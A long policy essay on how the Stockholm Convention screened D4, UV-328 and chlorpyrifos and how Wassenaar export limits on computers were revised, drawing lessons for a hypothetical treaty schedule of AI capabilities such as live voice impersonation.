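The chemicals McLachlan discussed have not become the false negatives he feared. The members listed PFOA in 2019 and another relative, PFHxS, in 2022. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reports that they added a group, the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, in 2025. But the committee could use monitoring data on these chemicals only because they had already spread to remote regions. Laboratory tests can show that a new chemical passes a cutoff before anyone releases it, whereas the alternative evidence often appears only after the pollution. If the laboratory test is the wrong one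 for a new chemical, the committee may have to wait until the chemical has spread.

The entries for the acids also cover "related compounds", so listing the acids has not settled which substances are covered. In 2026 the committee was still asking for comments on an indicative list of these compounds, according to the British government notice *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026).

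### D4 passes every test, but in different places

McLachlan uses D4 (octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane) to show the opposite error, a false positive. D4 is a volatile compound that manufacturers use mainly to make silicones and have also put in cosmetics. On a first reading, it meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | Result for D4 | Where the result applies |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life of 242 to 365 days in sediment | Sediment; the half-life in water is a matter of days |
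| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration factor of 12,400 | Fish; D4 does not build up in mammals |
| Long-range transport | Similar winter levels in the air over Svalbard, in the Arctic, and over southern Sweden | Air |
| Adverse effects | Harm to fish and water fleas above about 5 micrograms per litre | Water |

The older pollutants met the criteria in the same place. They reached remote waters, persisted there, and built up in the animals and poisoned them. D4 reaches the Arctic by air, but little of it passes into the water. Most of what does breaks down before it can settle in the sediment, where it would persist.

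McLachlan cites a computer simulation by Xu and Wania that compared D4 with PCB 180, a classic pollutant. They assumed that industry released 1,000 tonnes of each into the air every year. After 30 years, about 200 tonnes of PCB 180 had accumulated in the Arctic, but only about half a kilogram of D4. In another run, they stopped D4 emissions after 40 years, and the amount in the global environment fell about 300-fold within six months. D4 becomes harmful at about a tenth of its solubility in water, and McLachlan doubts that remote waters could ever reach that concentration.

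McLachlan therefore wants the committee to rely less on the separate criteria and more on comparing exposure with effects. A proposer would estimate how much of a chemical reaches animals and people in remote places and compare that with the lowest level known to do harm. The second paragraph of Annex D already calls for such a comparison "where possible" but gives no method, and McLachlan thinks only models can combine the necessary data. He accepts that each model, like each regulation, suits some chemicals better than others.

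EU regulators disagree about D4. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016) suggested nominating it. In mid-2023 the EU's chemicals agency opened a wider draft for comment, covering D4 and two similar compounds, D5 and D6, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU proposes restricting D4, D5, D6 as persistent organic pollutants* (2023). The draft accepts that models predict little transfer from air to land and water, but argues that they rest on uncertain inputs and leave out the way these compounds stick to mineral particles in the air. It also relies on measurements from remote places, such as sediment from the Norwegian Arctic, where the highest level of D4 was about seven times the highest level of PFOA. Companies make or import at least 100,000 tonnes of D4 a year in Europe, so even a small fraction reaching land and water could matter.

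These measurements show that D4 is present in remote places, but they are weaker evidence that long-range transport put it there. The draft itself mentions Arctic settlements and cruise ships as local sources, and two publications have disputed the reliability of the main Antarctic study. *Are Cyclic Volatile Methylsiloxanes POPs* (2024) replied that the compounds' accumulation in land and water far from their sources is "negligible", and objected to the argument that it does not matter how much is deposited.

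The dispute is partly about hazard and risk. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment considered a substance with these properties a concern even if little of it is deposited. The critics answer that the convention is about chemicals whose transport is likely to cause significant harm. At the screening stage, Annex D requires only the "potential" for transport and transfer, which favours the EU. The words about likely and significant harm come from the next stage, the risk profile, where D4 would face a harder test.

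Some parties to the dispute also have financial ties to the silicone industry. The industry association Silicones Europe "strongly disagrees" with a nomination and points out that about 98% of the three compounds' use is as a building block for silicones. The manufacturer Evonik (2025) argues that bioaccumulation criteria designed for carbon-based chemicals do not suit siloxanes, which are partly inorganic. McLachlan has had research funding from the silicone industry, among other sources, although he declared no outside funding for the 2018 paper. Regardless of his funding, anyone can check his argument about where the criteria apply against the published half-lives.

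The committee has not had to rule on D4. The two new proposals for its September 2026 meeting both concerned brominated flame retardants, according to ChemRadar (2026).

### UV-328 and the seabirds

Manufacturers add UV-328 to plastics to protect them from sunlight. Switzerland proposed listing it in May 2020, and in January 2021 the committee accepted that it met the screening criteria, as the Food Packaging Forum reported. Some members still had doubts about how it travels, which the committee took up at the next stage, in January 2022. Annex D mentions transport by air, water and migratory species, but nobody had settled whether floating plastic counts as transport by water, or plastic in a bird's stomach as transport by a migratory species.

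Andreas Buser, the Swiss observer who drafted the risk profile, presented several findings to the committee, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Researchers had found UV-328 in seabirds on remote islands. The birds with high levels had plastic in their stomachs, and their prey did not contain matching levels, so the plastic was the likely source. Experiments had shown that UV-328 leaches from plastic into water slowly or hardly at all, so a fragment could carry it a long way. According to training slides from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the levels of additives in the birds' preen oil did not rise and fall with those of PCBs, so the two probably had different sources.

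The members from Japan and China wanted more discussion of the role of plastics. An observer from China advised caution until the committee had finished its guidance on long-range transport. The European Chemical Industry Council objected that considering plastic debris would turn a convention about chemicals into one about products. The objection has some merit, because plastic debris drifts across oceans, and if the committee accepted it as a carrier, many plastic additives could meet the transport criterion. But UV-328 does the same harm to a bird however it gets there, and Annex D does not exclude transport by plastic.

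The committee moved UV-328 forward without settling the question about plastic debris. Supporters dropped marine plastics from the concluding statement of the risk profile, and the committee accepted a Chinese suggestion to refer to precaution, though several supporters said they saw no uncertainty that called for it. The members listed UV-328 in 2023. In 2025 they reopened the entry to exempt certain tapes and adhesives for aircraft, the first time they had done this for any chemical. A state that proposes another plastic additive will probably have to argue about debris again.

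### Numbers against judgment

Cutoffs let a company test a chemical before it builds a factory, and they let a state with few laboratories support a proposal with a published measurement. They also narrow the argument. When the committee was reviewing Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, alongside UV-328, it accepted that the chemical met the criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation and long-range transport. The members could not agree on adverse effects, the one criterion without a number. Christina Tolfsen, the Norwegian member, suggested that the committee was demanding more data on this criterion than on the others.

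But whether a chemical meets a numerical cutoff can depend on how it was measured. According to the EU draft, the half-life of D4 at 24°C was at least 242 days in one sediment and 47 days in another. Its bioconcentration factor was 12,400 in fathead minnows and between 3,000 and 4,000 in two carp studies. Annex D does not specify the temperature, the type of sediment or the species of fish, so D4 can pass or fail two of the cutoffs depending on which study a committee relies on.

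Producers can also change their products to fall outside a numerical limit, especially one in the entry itself. The members had listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial additives, from a chlorine content of 48% by weight. In 2022 Britain proposed listing the medium-chain kind from 45%. An American observer warned that this gap would lead to a switch to short-chain products just below 48%. A campaign group suggested that producers had already moved from short chains to medium ones after the earlier listing. The Swiss observer wanted a limit of 42% or lower, and an EU observer preferred to count chlorine atoms rather than measure weight. The members listed the medium-chain kind in 2025, with exemptions.

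A cutoff also reflects what its drafters knew. McLachlan points out that all but one of the 16 chemicals the members had added by the time he wrote contained chlorine or bromine, like the original 12. He thinks this may mean that the procedure is poor at finding other kinds of pollutant. Or chlorinated and brominated chemicals may be the worst pollutants, and his figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

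Judgment works better for new cases, but it gives later proposers less guidance. Guardans writes that the committee does not always specify which data satisfied the transport criterion. For the pesticide dicofol, only one study had detected the chemical in the Arctic, and it is unclear which transport route the committee used that study for. The annex does not define "distant", and for UV-328 the committee treated Lake Superior, which has several cities on its shores, as a remote location. Judgment also leaves room for bargaining by governments, which nominate the experts. The wording on UV-328 resulted from a compromise.

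The convention's mixture of the two works fairly well, mainly because screening is only the first stage. McLachlan considers wrongly passing a chemical less serious than wrongly rejecting one, since the committee can correct a wrong pass in the risk profile, although it wastes the committee's time and leaves producers uncertain. An AI schedule that listed capabilities directly after screening would have no later stage to catch a case like D4.

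### What an AI version would need

An AI schedule could copy the form of Annex D by setting a numerical threshold and accepting equivalent evidence as an alternative. The entry below is an invented example, and no state or organisation has proposed it.

In an invented example, an AI system would meet the criterion for live voice impersonation if (a) in the reference test, at least 30% of listeners believe throughout a ten-minute phone call that they are talking to a person they know, or (b) other evidence shows that it can impersonate people well enough to justify a review.

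The 30% would mean little unless the test gave stable results. News coverage does not change how fish respond to a chemical, but people who have heard about voice fraud listen more carefully, so the same AI system might score 35% one year and 20% the next. Chemists often compare a new substance with a well-known one, as Xu and Wania did with PCB 180. Testers could do the same by including an older, unchanged AI system in every round and reporting how much better the new system did. They would also need a supply of unpublished test calls, because developers could train a system on the published ones.

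The parties would also have to agree on a measuring method. The result would depend on the language, the quality of the line, how many recordings of the real person the system had, and whether the testers could adjust the system or switch off its safeguards. Annex D can leave out such details partly because the OECD publishes standard methods for testing chemicals. Even with those methods, laboratories have reached very different results for D4. Without agreed methods, a proposer could choose conditions that give 31% and the developer conditions that give 29%.

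The cutoff also needs a reason. If professional mimics fool 30% of listeners in the same test, the cutoff could be set there, because a system above that level would give a fraudster something that hiring a person could not. A stated reason would also help the parties revise the entry. If banks stopped trusting voices on the telephone, an impersonator would be less dangerous, and the parties could see that the entry no longer needed to be so strict. Annex D does not explain why the factor for fish is 5,000 and not 4,000, so a member who wanted to change it would have little basis for an argument.

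Route (b) is as vague as "otherwise sufficiently persistent". It would be more useful if it named the kinds of evidence that count, such as confirmed frauds with surviving recordings, or results from a different test that is at least as hard. It would also have to cover a system that fools people in text messages and never makes a call. Such a system would fall short of a number based on calls, just as PFOA fell short of a number based on buildup in fish, although PFOA's main danger to people may come from drinking water.

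The D4 problem could arise if the entry also had criteria such as wide availability and evidence of harm. A company's research version might pass the voice test with its safeguards off, while the public can use only a weaker version that fails, and the known frauds might involve another developer's system. A proposal combining these results would appear to meet every criterion, although no single system did. The entry would need to require that one version of a system, with the same tools and safeguards, meet every criterion.

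## Chlorpyrifos: precaution, burden of proof and economic interests in one listing

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that disrupts the nervous system, and farmers spray it on crops such as rice and cotton. Members of the Stockholm Convention's review committee agreed that it was poisonous but disagreed about whether it did harm far from the fields, the kind of harm the convention covers. The EU's chemicals agency had a draft proposal ready in October 2020, according to Food Packaging Forum's *UV-328, PFCAs, chlorinated paraffins move closer to global restrictions* (2022), and the conference of the parties listed the pesticide in May 2025. Between those dates, governments had to apply the treaty's rules on precaution to a product that several of them made, sold or relied on.

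### The procedure and its two precaution clauses

The procedure is in Article 8 of the convention, which InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, reproduces. It has five steps.

| Step | What has to be decided | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether the file contains the information Annex D requires | The secretariat does not forward it |
| Screening (Annex D) | Whether the chemical meets the four criteria | The committee sets the proposal aside; a member state may resubmit it and, after a second refusal, appeal to the conference |
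| Risk profile (Annex E) | Whether the chemical is likely, because it travels far, to do significant harm that warrants global action | The committee sets the proposal aside; a member state may ask the conference to order a second look, and may appeal if that fails |
| Risk management evaluation (Annex F) | Which controls are possible, what they would cost and what could replace the chemical | There is no pass mark; the committee weighs the results in its recommendation |
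| Conference | Whether to list the chemical, and with what controls | The chemical stays off the list |

The committee must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. A decision by vote needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, while the conference needs three-quarters.

Article 8 mentions precaution twice. At the risk-profile stage, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." At the final stage, the conference must take account of any scientific uncertainty and decide "in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical.

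Under the clause on certainty, a committee member who accepts that a chemical probably does harm cannot hold it back because another study might show otherwise. But the committee still has to find that the chemical is likely to cause significant harm as a result of its long-range transport, so a mere possibility of harm is not enough. The clause on the conference's decision is vaguer. It presumably favours listing in a doubtful case, but the article has no test for whether a decision was precautionary, and a state that votes against a listing does not have to give reasons.

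Neither clause moves the burden of proof to manufacturers. The proposing state must supply the evidence for screening, and the proposal fails if the committee finds that evidence too weak. Precaution lowers the standard of proof only for a proposal that has already passed screening. The appeal rules also help proposers, because Article 8 lets a state challenge a refusal but not a decision to proceed. A state that thinks a chemical should have failed has to argue the point again at the next step.

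### Screening in January 2022

The EU had already banned chlorpyrifos when it proposed the listing. Valentina Bertato, the Belgian member, presented the proposal to the committee. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, most of her figures fell short of the numerical cutoffs. In one study that had not followed the official test guidelines, the half-life in sediment was 144 days, below the six-month cutoff. The bioconcentration factor in fish ranged from 440 to 5,100, so only the top of the range passed the cutoff of 5,000. Models did not predict that chlorpyrifos would travel far.

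The case therefore rested on other evidence that Annex D allows. Researchers had found chlorpyrifos in sea ice, snow, seawater and Arctic wildlife, more often and at higher concentrations than other pesticides in the same studies. Bertato argued that because the pesticide is so toxic, even moderate build-up in animals is a serious concern. She also thought tests in soil and water had overestimated how fast it breaks down, because some of it evaporates.

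Ved Prakash Mishra, the Indian member, replied that the concentrations were low, that chlorpyrifos does not cause cancer and that some of the studies had not been peer reviewed. He and Jianxin Hu, the Chinese member, also pointed out that chlorpyrifos breaks down quickly in air. Mishra later gave a half-life of 14 hours, below the two-day cutoff in Annex D. Hu considered the pesticide highly toxic but thought it did not meet the criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation, and he insisted that all the criteria count equally. An observer from the United States, which is not a party to the convention, objected to adjusting the measured figures because doing so would set a precedent.

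These objections were reasonable, but the findings from remote regions are better evidence of transport than the models are. If researchers keep finding a pesticide in places where nobody uses it, it must get there from elsewhere, even if nobody can yet explain how. The findings are weaker evidence of persistence, since heavy use can keep replacing a chemical that breaks down fairly quickly. On this point the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, cited the committee's own earlier decision that the pesticide dicofol was persistent, although the evidence came only from cold regions.

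Fifteen members spoke in favour of advancing the proposal. Mishra still objected after the chair, Peter Dawson, pointed out that the transport criterion could be met in more than one way. Dawson offered to put members' comments in the meeting report and asked again whether they could adopt the decision. The committee adopted it, apparently without a vote. The convention requires either consensus or a two-thirds majority, so adoption without a vote followed the rules only if Mishra had dropped the objection. The Stockholm Convention Secretariat (2022) then wrote to governments that the committee was "satisfied" that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria.

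### The risk profile and the missing link

In September 2022 the committee met in Rome to review the draft risk profile. Annex E required it to consider sources, monitoring data, existing national assessments and exposure, including from long-range transport. Caren Rauert, the German member who drafted the profile, reported that chlorpyrifos had been found in polar bears, ringed seals and human breast milk, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022* (2022).

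More members had doubts this time. John Mumbo of Kenya cited a study in his country in which chlorpyrifos disappeared in less than 30 days. Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan, who had supported the pesticide's move to this stage, mentioned a Japanese study that found no bioaccumulation. Salah Soliman of Egypt criticised the comparisons with listed pollutants. Farmers still use chlorpyrifos widely, whereas the other chemicals had been out of use for years, so higher levels of chlorpyrifos in the environment do not show that it lasts longer. This is a good argument against the comparison, but it does not explain how the pesticide reached places with no local source.

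The committee agreed that chlorpyrifos was toxic but disagreed about whether the amounts reaching remote regions did harm. Soliman thought they were too small to matter. Campaigners answered that the EU's food safety agency had been unable to set any safe level of exposure. That weakens Soliman's argument, since calling a dose harmless requires some idea of what dose is safe. But regulators may be unable to set a safe level because they lack data, so their failure to set one does not prove that traces in the Arctic make anyone ill.

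The precaution clause was meant for this kind of disagreement. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents people who eat Arctic seals and fish, quoted it and asked the committee to proceed. Hu warned that if precaution were enough, every chemical that reached this stage would pass. He was right that the clause cannot replace a finding that harm is likely. But several members were asking for more data on a pesticide that, according to Rauert, was already one of the substances with the most data. An Austrian observer could not see what further information would change their minds.

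The committee deferred its decision for a year. At Dawson's previous meeting, in January, it had adopted the risk profile for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant whose toxicity members had disputed. It recognised that the toxicity data were limited, cited the rule on scientific certainty and invited revisions if better evidence came in. The evidence on Dechlorane Plus was arguably thinner, since its toxicity was in doubt. Economic interests may explain part of the difference. The only remaining manufacturer of Dechlorane Plus was in China, which was already planning a ban. According to Down To Earth's *United Nations Environment Programme's proposal to list chlorpyrifos as POP*, India had approved chlorpyrifos for 18 crops, made about 24,000 tonnes of it, nearly half the world's supply, and exported half of what it made. But two chemicals are too few to establish a pattern, and the committee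 had also deferred Dechlorane Plus once before adopting its risk profile.

### Did the opponents want evidence or time?

Scientists and campaigners who wanted a listing had reason to suspect that opponents were trying to delay a decision. The committee had taken nine years to finish the risk profile of short-chain chlorinated paraffins. In Down To Earth's *India opposes inclusion of insecticide Chlorpyrifos at Stockholm Convention*, the policy researcher Narasimha Donthi Reddy said he suspected that industrial lobbying was behind India's position.

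The year's delay probably did not postpone the listing, though. In Rome the committee adopted risk profiles for two other groups, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, and the conference listed both at the same 2025 meeting as chlorpyrifos. The conference meets every two years, and even if chlorpyrifos had passed in September 2022, the committee would have needed another meeting for the risk management evaluation and would have missed the conference of May 2023. An opponent would have needed a second deferral to delay the listing.

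The members' decision also recorded that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria and asked only for information on harm resulting from long-range transport. Mario Rodas of Ecuador, who chaired the negotiations on the text, said this was meant to stop members from arguing about the criteria again the next year.

Neither side's motives show whether its arguments were right. India had a large financial stake, but members from Kenya, Egypt and Japan also raised doubts, and some of the doubts were sound. The EU had an economic interest too, because its farmers could no longer use chlorpyrifos and a worldwide ban would take a cheap pesticide away from their competitors. By 2025 the committee had passed chlorpyrifos through both remaining stages and recommended a listing.

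India also resisted the listing of an earlier pesticide, endosulfan, and the committee settled the matter by voting. A majority carried the decision at all three committee stages, starting with screening in 2008, and the conference listed endosulfan in 2011. The votes clearly defeated India's members, and later meetings could rely on that result. With chlorpyrifos, the committee avoided a vote in January 2022 and then had to postpone the next decision because it had no consensus. Voting did not remove the pressure from farming states, however, since the endosulfan entry also included exemptions for particular crops and pests.

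### Why danger comes before cost

The committee first screens a chemical, mainly for hazard, and then adds exposure in the risk profile. It considers economics only after these two stages, under Annex F. That annex covers the cost of each control measure; the price, safety and availability of alternatives; the effects on public health, farming, wildlife and jobs; and whether countries have the means to enforce the controls.

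This order has practical advantages. Farmers' need for a pesticide doesn't change how poisonous it is, but a committee that weighed both at once could quietly lower its estimate of the danger to protect a harvest. If the danger is on record first, governments that decide to tolerate it have to do so openly. The order also saves work, because nobody has to study the alternatives to a chemical that turns out not to be a global problem. Danger and alternatives also require different evidence. Toxicologists can judge a risk profile, but farmers and manufacturers know more about what could replace a product.

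In January 2022 several members kept to this order. Vilma Morales of Peru expected a ban to be difficult but still supported further review because of chlorpyrifos's toxicity. When others raised the economic effects, a Swiss observer reminded them that those belonged to later stages.

The committee also departed from this order in other places. Svitlana Sukhorebra of Ukraine raised the question of alternatives at the screening stage, warning that farmers might switch to related pesticides that were just as bad. Tamara Kukharchyk of Belarus feared that without a global listing, the EU's ban would push more chlorpyrifos into her country. On the other chemicals that week, Mishra asked for information on the economic effects of global action before the committee had finished judging their danger. The same government-nominated experts judge the danger and then the costs, so a member who expects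 a chemical to be expensive to replace can ask for one more study at the risk-profile stage without mentioning money.

### The exemptions

The conference took up the recommendation in Geneva in the spring of 2025. India opposed the listing, and many governments said that no alternative had proved effective in their conditions and that their food supply was at risk. After establishing that nobody wanted a general exemption for farming, the negotiators tried to narrow the requests to specific pairs of crop and pest, but governments kept adding more pairs.

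In early May the conference added chlorpyrifos to Annex A, the list of chemicals to be eliminated. The exemptions cover agreed pairs of crop and pest, the control of locusts, leaf-cutting ants and cattle ticks, and the protection of building foundations from termites and wood borers. Down To Earth counted 22 exemptions in *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports no vote, and A D Dileep Kumar of the Pesticide Action Network in India called the result a "global consensus".

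The committee had already studied which uses needed an exemption, and it had not found many of the newly requested ones necessary. One delegate complained that the late requests, for chlorpyrifos and for the chlorinated paraffins, had "bypassed rigorous review". The EU asked members to stop making late requests, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself asked for exemptions for military uses of the paraffins. Nobody tested the late requests as the committee had tested the earlier ones, though some may have been justified, since a committee of 31 people cannot know every pest in every country.

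The treaty limits the damage by making exemptions temporary. Under Article 4, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), a country has to register to use an exemption, and the registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect. A country that wants more time must report why it still needs the exemption, and the conference can extend it by up to five years. The burden of proof thus shifts from the state that wants a ban, which has to show danger under Article 8, to the state that wants to keep using the chemical, which has to show need. In practice the conference can be generous. At the same meeting, it gave South Korea four more years to use a listed chemical in firefighting foam.

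A state can also avoid a listing altogether. Members can opt out within a year of the formal notice, and some declared when they joined that no new entry would bind them until they ratified it. India, the largest objector, made this declaration, so it does not have to give up chlorpyrifos until it ratifies the listing.

Days after the Stockholm decision, the same governments failed to add chlorpyrifos to the Rotterdam Convention, whose import rules are much milder than a ban. Campaigners had wanted those rules to cover trade for the exempted uses, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*. As with chrysotile asbestos, the need for consensus let a few states block the listing. A listing's chances seem to depend less on its strictness than on whether opponents can be outvoted or offered exemptions.

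### What an AI procedure could copy

An AI treaty could use the same order, with a first stage on danger alone and a second on benefits and substitutes. In the invented entry for live voice impersonation, the first stage would cover whether a system can fool people on the telephone and whether this is likely to do serious harm. Film studios and patients who have lost their voices would wait until the second stage to explain why they need a voice that nobody can tell from a real person's, and whether something safer would do. A patient might manage with a voice that listeners recognise as artificial. A studio that dubs films needs a convincing voice but not one that can answer questions live.

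The separation would be worth having even though the same ability makes an AI system both useful and dangerous, as with chlorpyrifos, which farmers buy because it is toxic. The treaty should give the two stages to different people. The experts on danger would have less reason to let the cost of a listing affect their view of the risk if they had no part in the second stage and were not government nominees. Their findings should also stay settled unless new evidence appears, as the committee tried to ensure in Rome.

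Late exemptions need a stricter rule than the Stockholm Convention has. A closing date for requests would help, but some users do not know in time what they need. In September 2022 an aerospace association told the committee that its industry did not require an exemption for the plastic additive UV-328. After the listing, the additive turned up in tapes and adhesives, affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft. An AI treaty could allow late requests, but any exemption granted would lapse after a year unless the second-stage experts supported it. Hospitals that discovered they depended on a listed system would have time to make their case, and a company could not get a long exemption just by waiting until the conference.

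The burden of proof would need more changes. Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention only invites governments and observers to send information, which worked tolerably for chlorpyrifos because scientists had published so much about it. But developers hold much of the evidence about their AI systems. If a proposing state had to make the first case, as it does under the convention, an AI treaty should require developers to answer the committee's questions and let the committee count a refusal against them. The treaty could also adopt the convention's rule that information on health and safety is not confidential, with an exception for test details that would help someone cause harm.

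An AI treaty could not copy the chlorpyrifos timetable, because developers replace their AI models within months, while chlorpyrifos was essentially the same substance in 2025 as in 2020. A capability that passed the first stage could immediately become subject to a light interim duty, such as reporting which systems have it and who can use them. Governments would then have some information even if the second stage took a year or two.

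## Export controls on computers and AI model weights: availability, control and removal

The members of the Stockholm Convention listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos over the objection of India, which made nearly half of the world's supply. Governments that coordinate export controls would have given India's supply far more weight. They try not to control goods, even dangerous ones, that buyers can easily get from a country outside their group, because the control would reduce their own exporters' sales without keeping the goods from anyone.

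The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Its 42 participating states include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. It is a voluntary forum, not a treaty. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members decide by consensus and it has a small secretariat in Vienna. Every year, members revise two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. Exporters normally need a licence for listed goods, but listing does not ban the goods or restrict their use at home. The current lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page include changes from December 2025, so members still agree on some entries even though Russia and Ukraine both belong.

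### The Wassenaar criteria

The criteria for dual-use items, reproduced in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), fit on half a page. An item must be one of the "major or key elements" in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then evaluate it against four further criteria:

- whether buyers can get it outside the participating states (foreign availability)
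- whether governments can effectively control its export
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case the Arrangement normally leaves it alone

The criteria give no relative importance to each factor and set no numerical thresholds, so members judge for themselves how much foreign supply is too much. US regulations are a little more exact. Officials who assess foreign availability look for goods of comparable quality, available from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective.

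The dual-use list also has two stricter tiers, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. An item's tier depends mostly on how directly it serves advanced military capabilities and how much its spread would harm the Arrangement's aims, but an item that anyone can buy may never be listed at all.

The chemical treaties have no equivalent of the first two criteria. The Stockholm committee does not ask whether a country outside the convention could go on making a pesticide, and the wide use of chlorine in waterworks is no argument against banning it as a weapon. This is because the systems have different purposes. An export control is meant to deny a rival something, so it achieves nothing once the rival can make it or buy it elsewhere. A treaty ban governs members' own conduct, and it can do some good even if outsiders ignore it, since each country that stops spraying a pollutant reduces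 the pollution.

An AI schedule could require developers to test a system before selling it, or to keep a model's files inside certain countries. If a foreign rival had the same ability, testing would still protect customers, but keeping the files in those countries would not achieve much.

The specification criterion would be difficult to meet for AI in either case. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators, academics and other states interpret the same entries differently, even though most entries describe physical goods. Wassenaar members often have to repair the wording, and their 2013 control on intrusion software is a notorious example. In 2015 they replaced the phrase "adapted for use in war" in entries on biological agents with a definition, because the phrase did not describe the scope accurately. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*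 (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind all such controls: that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control transfers of technology and can define the items. All three are doubtful for an AI capability.

Overlap with other regimes could also matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids its members to help anyone make a chemical weapon, with or without an AI system, so some states would probably object to a schedule entry covering the same conduct.

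Items that are not on the Wassenaar lists can still need an export licence. In 2003 members agreed to require one for unlisted dual-use items bound for a country under an arms embargo, if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be for military use. This rule partly serves the same purpose as the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it covers far fewer cases.

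### Raising the limits on computers

Export controls on computers have tested these criteria for three decades. Governments limited exports of fast computers because weapons designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions, aircraft and submarines, and intelligence services use them to break codes. Until 2006 the United States measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export anything faster than a set limit to countries such as China and Russia.

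GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, counted seven revisions of the limits between 1993 and January 2002 (*Export Controls*, 2002). Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, equivalent to doubling it about every ten months. The table gives the main figures for China and Russia, taken from GAO up to 2002 and after that from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls.

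| Date | Limit | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Foreign availability |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Rapid technical change |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | Powerful servers about to go on general sale |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Chinese machines of similar power |
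| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8.0 | Technical advances |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 | Ordinary business servers approaching the old limit |

On the newer scale, the limit rose about 93-fold in 17 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that members chose 70 to allow for a few years' growth in computer performance before another increase. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the limit was only rising in line with performance.

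The evidence for these increases was often poor. A Stanford University study of foreign supply was a key element in the 1996 decision, but GAO found two significant limitations in it in an earlier report, also called *Export Controls*. In a December 2001 report to Congress, the administration predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO asked the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Several others did not plan to until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. Commerce had not formally assessed foreign availability. Its officials explained that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

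The evidence of danger received even less attention. The US nuclear weapons agency concluded in a 2001 report that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers. A year later, buyers in China could get computers up to 19 times as fast without a licence. According to Defense Department figures, computers at or below this new limit met 98% of the department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control. The department had not completed the studies of the security impact that the law required.

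In the Stockholm procedure, the committee records its finding of danger before governments weigh the costs. If US officials had first recorded the danger in this way, they might still have raised the limit, because an unworkable control provides no protection. But Congress and the public would have known how much security they were giving up.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

In the 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster to work on one problem. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a technical committee advising Commerce reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 limit was 28,000, so a Russian or Chinese laboratory needed a licence to import one machine of 30,000 MTOPS but could buy the parts of a cluster more than twice as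 fast without one. According to an analysis from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

Clusters were an imperfect substitute, though. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single high-performance machine. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible.

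In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because foreign laboratories could build clusters, and in 2002 it criticised the higher limit because some countries had found clusters difficult to build. Both criticisms can be right, because a substitute can be good enough to weaken a control without removing its effect entirely. This is why the US test of "comparable quality" is more useful than "foreign availability" alone.

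Controls can also fail after a licensed sale. The United States attached conditions to licences, such as where a computer had to stay, and sent officials to check. By January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding, and the Chinese government decided when they could take place.

MTOPS also ranked computers badly, although it was clear and objective, as the third Wassenaar criterion requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted the short, simple operations that cheap processors perform for sound and video, which could double a machine's apparent scientific power. It arguably also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered most for national security.

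The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic. It is a computer's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of such calculations a second), multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. In 2006 the limit was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one at 2.5. This was high enough to free from control clusters like those that Chinese institutions already had on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, but it still covered specialised machines that few countries could make.

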